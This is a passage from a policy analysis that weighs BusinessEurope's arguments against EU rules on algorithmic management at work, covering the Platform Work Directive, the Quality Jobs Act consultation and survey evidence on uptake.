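In *The deregulation wave reaches social Europe*, the law professor Alemanno (2026) accused BusinessEurope of relabelling workers' rights as "administrative burdens" and trying to weaken laws before anyone could tell whether they worked. His examples were pay transparency and working time, but the criticism can extend to human oversight, which, on this view, BusinessEurope supports only while it is voluntary. BusinessEurope agreed in 2020 that humans should keep control over machines and AI at work, but it wants to reduce the burden of Articles 10 and 11, which turn a similar idea into enforceable duties.

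BusinessEurope can reply that an employer may accept the principle and still object to the paperwork. For example, a platform could have a trained person decide every suspension and see little value in a formal evaluation every two years. BusinessEurope's *Stepping up EU simplification efforts in the field of social affairs* (2026), which summarises the February proposals, promises simplification "without diminishing workers' rights". In June, BusinessEurope's *Lessons drawn from Ecorys study on regulatory burden* (2026) repeated the objection to rules that "micro-manage" how employers meet EU requirements. That objection is consistent with the 2020 agreement, which left the methods to employers and workers.

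The reply answers the charge of outright contradiction well, but it does not account for everything BusinessEurope has sought. In both 2022 and 2023, BusinessEurope counted trained oversight staff among the burdens. Paying people who have the time and authority to overrule the software is the main cost of human control, and it isn't paperwork. Written reasons are a closer case, because they are paperwork for the platform but also the courier's best means of finding the mistake. BusinessEurope's wish to exclude semi-automated decisions concerned the scope of the rules.

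The word "simplify" in the 2026 requests is ambiguous for Articles 10 and 11. It could mean evaluating less often, which would support BusinessEurope's reply, or deleting the rule that a human must decide on suspensions, which would support the charge.

The two amendments that Agence Europe describes could also affect more than paperwork, depending on how BusinessEurope drafted them. A merged definition would change little for the courier if it still covered systems that support decisions as well as those that take them. If it left out the word "support", a platform could again argue that the rules didn't apply to her suspension because an employee had approved it. Aligning the data limits with the GDPR could let platforms process some information that Article 7 now forbids, such as health data, with the person's explicit consent.

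## BusinessEurope's case against a general law on algorithmic management

The Platform Work Directive protects a courier whose app suspends her, but not a supermarket employee whose shifts are set by software. On 17 December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workplaces. Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, and the Commission can decline such a request if it gives reasons. The Commission replied by letter on 10 March 2026, according to its *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026). By then it was consulting the social partners on its own broader plan, the Quality Jobs Act.

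The first phase of that consultation opened on 4 December 2025. The second ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026, after which the social partners could negotiate an agreement (European Commission, 2026). Algorithmic management is one of five priority areas. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* noted during the second phase that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several instruments. The Commission had still published nothing by 7 December, when Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reported that the act was due on 15 December and that trade unions wanted it reworked.

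BusinessEurope makes its case against new rules mainly in a policy orientation note of 13 December 2023 (BusinessEurope (2023)), written while the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive were still drafts, and in its reply of 27 January 2026 to the first phase of the consultation. Across the two documents, it argues that existing law is sufficient, that few ordinary companies use algorithmic management and the data are limited, and that new duties would slow the adoption of AI. It also argues that the Platform Work Directive suits only platforms, and that employers and unions find better solutions than legislators do.

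### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) recommends a law covering all workers and employers in the EU. The law would use the Platform Work Directive's definition of algorithmic management, so it would include software that only supports a manager's decision.

Employers would have to tell workers in writing what the systems do, which data they use and how they affect working conditions. Job applicants would get information about automated decisions in recruitment. Bans on processing certain personal data would closely resemble those in the Platform Work Directive. Employers would also have to keep "continuous, meaningful and effective human oversight" of all decisions that the systems take or support.

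The duties Parliament requested are broad. A café with six staff and an app that proposes the weekly rota would probably have to explain the app in writing and show that someone oversees it. It would probably not have to consult workers' representatives, because Parliament tied consultation to a 2002 directive that exempts very small firms. Parliament also wanted the burden to reflect the employer's size and the level of risk. It asked the Commission to carry out an impact assessment and test the effects on competitiveness and small firms before proposing anything. BusinessEurope asks for much the same checks, so they disagree less about procedure than about whether there is a gap in existing law.

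### Existing law

In January 2026, BusinessEurope listed ten EU laws that already govern AI at work, including the GDPR, the AI Act and directives on health and safety, consultation and equal treatment. BDA, the German employers' confederation, made the same argument a few weeks later in its *Position paper on AI and algorithmic management at work* (2026). The European Parliament accepts that these laws are an important foundation but thinks they leave gaps.

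The 2023 note relies heavily on Article 22 of the GDPR, which BusinessEurope reads as effectively prohibiting fully automated management decisions. But the note also says that algorithms in ordinary workplaces mostly assist managers rather than replace them. If that is right, most uses of these algorithms fall outside the article, which covers only fully automated decisions.

The note similarly claims that the AI Act's oversight rules prevent the use of fully automated decision-making tools at work. This overstates the rules. They do not require a person to make every decision, they do not yet apply, and they will never cover software that is not AI. BusinessEurope itself pointed out in 2026 that algorithmic management extends beyond AI.

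*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) argues that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or too much pressure. BusinessEurope has a good answer to part of this, because EU health and safety law already obliges employers to assess risks to their workers, and a target that exhausts people is such a risk. In its 2026 reply, BusinessEurope supported clarifying that the duty covers psychosocial risks, which suggests that the current wording is somewhat unclear. But a risk assessment would not tell the warehouse employee why she lost her shifts or oblige anyone to answer her complaint.

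BusinessEurope's argument about consultation is also reasonable. The 2002 directive already covers decisions that substantially change work organisation, whether or not technology is the cause. Parliament wants to specify that introducing new systems that affect pay, evaluation, tasks or working time counts as such a decision. If BusinessEurope's reading is correct, this would add little burden for companies that already comply.

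In practice, many workers seem to get little information. The European Parliament cites a survey in which fewer than half of people in work said their employer had told them about its use of digital technologies, although more than half of employers and managers said they had done so. Only 18% of workers had received a detailed explanation. The question covered far more than algorithmic management, so the answers suggest poor communication but do not show that employers broke the law.

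One of the note's examples weakens its case. Germany has additional rules on employees' data, but BusinessEurope reports that an independent German council found in January 2022 that these rules did not provide legal certainty. The council strongly recommended a law on the use of AI in employment.

BusinessEurope proposed a tool instead of new duties. The tool would bring together the existing requirements for employers using AI or algorithmic management, which would be useful to a small firm facing ten EU laws. It would help employers who do not know their duties, but it would not address problems where the law imposes no duties.

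### Uptake and evidence

In 2023, BusinessEurope said that the use of algorithmic management in traditional workplaces was "still very low" and that mostly large companies were adopting it, often as an experiment. In January 2026, it told the Commission that algorithmic management was "already firmly embedded in corporate workflows" and that new rules would disrupt them.

The two statements differ partly because the 2023 note counts only the use of AI to automate management tasks, whereas the 2026 reply includes other software. But BusinessEurope first argued that the practice was too rare to need a law, and now argues that it is too well established to disturb. The figures since 2023 make the earlier argument hard to sustain, at least under the broader definition.

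| What the survey or estimate measures | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies using at least one form of algorithmic management | Between a quarter and 80% | The estimates are very far apart |
| Small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU firms using AI or algorithmic management | 42% | It combines two different things and leaves out the largest firms |
| European companies using algorithmic management for evaluation | 35% | The survey did not cover every EU country |
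| EU workers whose performance a computer program monitors | 26.5% | The program may be very simple |
| EU workers who get tasks through a computer system | 27.4% | The system may only pass on a manager's choice |

The 42% comes from a Flash Eurobarometer survey published in October 2026, which Aloisi and De Stefano cite as evidence that algorithmic systems are becoming an ordinary part of management. The figure is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it might include firms that use AI only to write advertisements. Aloisi and De Stefano add that 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses. If that means 36% of the firms already using the technology, as the wording suggests, it comes to about 15% of all the firms surveyed. That is a minority but not a marginal one, and the survey left out the large companies that BusinessEurope considers the main adopters.

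The 35% comes from the OECD's six-country survey of managers, which included some countries outside Europe, while the other figures in the table come from the European Parliament. The OECD counted software that fully or partly automates managers' tasks, with or without AI. The figure is therefore relevant to the debate over a general law, since Parliament's proposal would cover software of both kinds. It does not refute BusinessEurope's narrower claim about AI, because most of the software in the survey did not use AI.

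BusinessEurope's argument about the data is stronger. An estimate that ranges from a quarter to 80% makes it hard to calculate what a law would cost or whom it would help. Parliament itself complains that the lack of detailed data on systems and the workers subject to them hinders policymaking. This is a reason to collect better data, and perhaps to begin with transparency duties, which would produce some of it.

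The note also infers from the low uptake that the effects are less severe than on platforms, but the number of firms using a system is little evidence of how it affects the people who work under it. BusinessEurope acknowledges evidence linking technology that enables algorithmic management to a faster pace of work in traditional workplaces, and describes warehouses where wearable devices monitor staff and set their picking targets. A more recent Eurofound study, cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, associates algorithmic performance monitoring with job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The monitoring may not have caused the strain, since employers may introduce it where work is already intense.

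Some of the note's evidence is more favourable to the technology. In OECD surveys of workers who use AI, 45% in finance and 43% in manufacturing thought AI had made their manager treat them more fairly. Workers subject to algorithmic management were less positive than other AI users. BusinessEurope suggests that this result may be too negative because the survey could identify only workers who knew that an algorithm was managing them, and others may have noticed no harm. That is possible, but workers who don't know about a system also can't tell whether it is the reason they missed a promotion.

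### Adoption and productivity

BusinessEurope argues that competitive companies create good jobs, and that new requirements would delay AI and widen Europe's productivity gap. Its 2026 reply compares expected growth of 0.9% in the EU in 2025 with 2.0% in the United States. It also cites the Draghi report on European competitiveness, which counted about 13,000 EU laws between 2019 and mid-2024 against roughly 3,000 American ones. ETUC, by contrast, told the Commission that better jobs were the "real answer" to the challenges facing the European economy, according to Agence Europe's *Quality jobs*.

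Neither the growth rates nor the number of laws isolates the effect of rules on workplace software. The reply does not estimate what a law on algorithmic management would cost, so it is hard to judge how much the duties would slow adoption. The cost would depend heavily on what the duties require. Writing a one-page explanation of a rota app takes little work, but continuous oversight of every recommendation could cancel much of the time the app saves.

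In the OECD's survey of managers, as reported by the European Parliament, 60% believed that algorithmic management improved the quality of their own decisions. This supports BusinessEurope's view that companies would lose a benefit if rules discouraged the use of these tools. But nearly two-thirds of managers had concerns about the tools they used: 28% cited unclear accountability for wrong decisions, 27% could not follow the software's logic, and 27% saw inadequate protection of workers' health. The survey recorded managers' opinions and did not measure the quality of decisions or workers' health. Still, a rule that settled who is responsible for a mistake would address a problem that managers themselves report.

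Factors other than regulation also slow adoption. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, a working paper on the limits of current rules, lists workforce resistance, high costs and legal questions among employers' difficulties. New duties could raise the costs, but clear rules might settle some of the legal questions. The 2023 note acknowledges that uncertainty about regulation discourages firms from using AI.

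An OECD experiment in three German firms gives more direct evidence on whether involving workers reduces the gains from technology. Aloisi and De Stefano report that consultation preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. This counts against the idea that every procedural duty hinders innovation, but it does not show that a legal duty would work as well as consultation in firms willing to take part in an experiment. The sample is also very small, and German works councils already have legal rights over technology that monitors staff, so the result may not hold in countries where employers and workers have less practice at consultation.

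Public opinion is similarly mixed. BusinessEurope cites a Eurobarometer survey in which 62% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively and 70% thought they improved productivity. Parliament cites the same 62%, but adds that 73% thought the technology made people work faster and 66% expected it to destroy more jobs than it created. More than 80% supported rules to protect workers' privacy, so many of those who viewed the technology positively evidently also wanted it regulated.

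BusinessEurope also wants public and private investment in skills, and lower compliance costs for small firms. The case for training is strong. According to the European Parliament, only 15% of workers took part in training to improve their AI skills in 2023, although 42% recognised that they needed it. Managers also need training to notice when a recommendation is wrong. But BusinessEurope treats skills mainly as a way to get more from AI. Workers who understand how a system scores them may still have no right to challenge their scores.

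### Platforms as a model

BusinessEurope calls the Platform Work Directive a *lex specialis*, a law for a particular situation, and says it cannot be the model for other workplaces. Platforms have depended on algorithms from the start, whereas an ordinary company usually adds them to an organisation that already has supervisors, personnel staff and perhaps a works council. In its 2023 note, BusinessEurope argues that the effects will therefore differ, and that the directive's definitions are too broad for ordinary companies.

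This is a fair objection to copying the directive in full. Its rules on suspending accounts protect people who may have no employment contract and can be cut off by a platform in seconds. An employee usually has protection against unfair dismissal and can go to a labour court. Requiring written reasons by the same deadlines for every shift change in a hospital would be excessive.

Other parts would transfer more easily. If software ranks two people by speed and recommends fewer hours for the slower one, both need to know what it measured, whether they deliver meals or pack boxes. The risk comes from what the software does and how much the manager relies on it. Aloisi and De Stefano therefore want common minimum rights across sectors, including independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. They also want the employer to remain responsible when an outside company supplies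 the software.

The *lex specialis* argument shows only that the Platform Work Directive does not automatically apply outside platform work. It is not a reason to reject a general law. It also fits poorly with BusinessEurope's list of ten existing laws, which includes the directive. The European Parliament's research service points out that the directive's safeguards apply only to people who work for platforms (EPRS, 2026).

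### Leaving it to employers and unions

In its 2026 reply, BusinessEurope said that agreements between social partners should take priority over additional EU legislation because employers and unions know the needs of their country and sector. It was open to social dialogue on algorithmic management, either in the social partners' joint work programme or in response to further consultations. The 2023 note had proposed that the social partners discuss a code of ethical principles, which they could revise as the technology changed. It mentioned a code of ten principles already adopted by the World Employment Confederation, which represents employment agencies.

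A code would be quicker to update than a directive, and companies might accept it more readily. But the social partners already have a flexible text on AI in the 2020 agreement, and their national members reported little action on its AI provisions in the first three years. Another voluntary document would need some means of enforcement to get better results.

The talks on telework and the right to disconnect were a harder test because this time the European social partners wanted a binding result. In June 2022, they committed to updating their 2002 telework agreement and having the EU turn the new text into a directive. The talks ended without an agreement in November 2023, a month before BusinessEurope published its note recommending discussions on a code. The Commission took up the subject itself and opened the second phase of its consultation on 25 July 2025.

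The two sides' later positions suggest why a deal was difficult. BusinessEurope argues that under working time law employees already need not work outside their hours, so the EU should make sure employers follow that law rather than create a new right. It wants companies to find their own arrangements, with training and awareness-raising to help people manage their connectivity. BusinessEurope (2025) began its October reply by stressing that working conditions in Europe are generally of high quality and that workers already have extensive legal protection. ETUC (2026) called for binding EU legislation, pointing to the growth of telework, more intense work and the risks of both.

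Employers thought a directive would add obligations where the law was already adequate, while unions thought an agreement that left the matter to companies would change too little. The failure of the talks does not prove that BusinessEurope negotiated in bad faith, since it had agreed to seek a binding text and unions can also refuse a compromise. But employers lose little when talks fail and no law follows, because they can carry on as before. Their preference for agreements is more convincing when they accept that the Commission may legislate if talks fail.

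The social partners had a similar opportunity to negotiate on algorithmic management in September 2026, when the second phase of the consultation closed. They apparently did not take it, since the Commission plans to publish its proposal in December. They could still negotiate under their own work programme, as BusinessEurope suggested, but only if ETUC agreed.

A law would not prevent employers and unions from reaching their own agreements on algorithmic management. Parliament wants member states to be able to let them implement or add to EU rules through collective agreements. Such rules could also involve workers earlier. In British call centres, Pannini and Benassi found that employers often consulted union representatives only after deciding to adopt AI, when the representatives had little say over its effects on pay or discipline. Aloisi and De Stefano want workers' representatives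 to bargain over a system's design and introduction, rather than just be notified shortly before it is installed. BusinessEurope opposes any obligation to bargain because it thinks collective agreements work only when both sides enter them freely.
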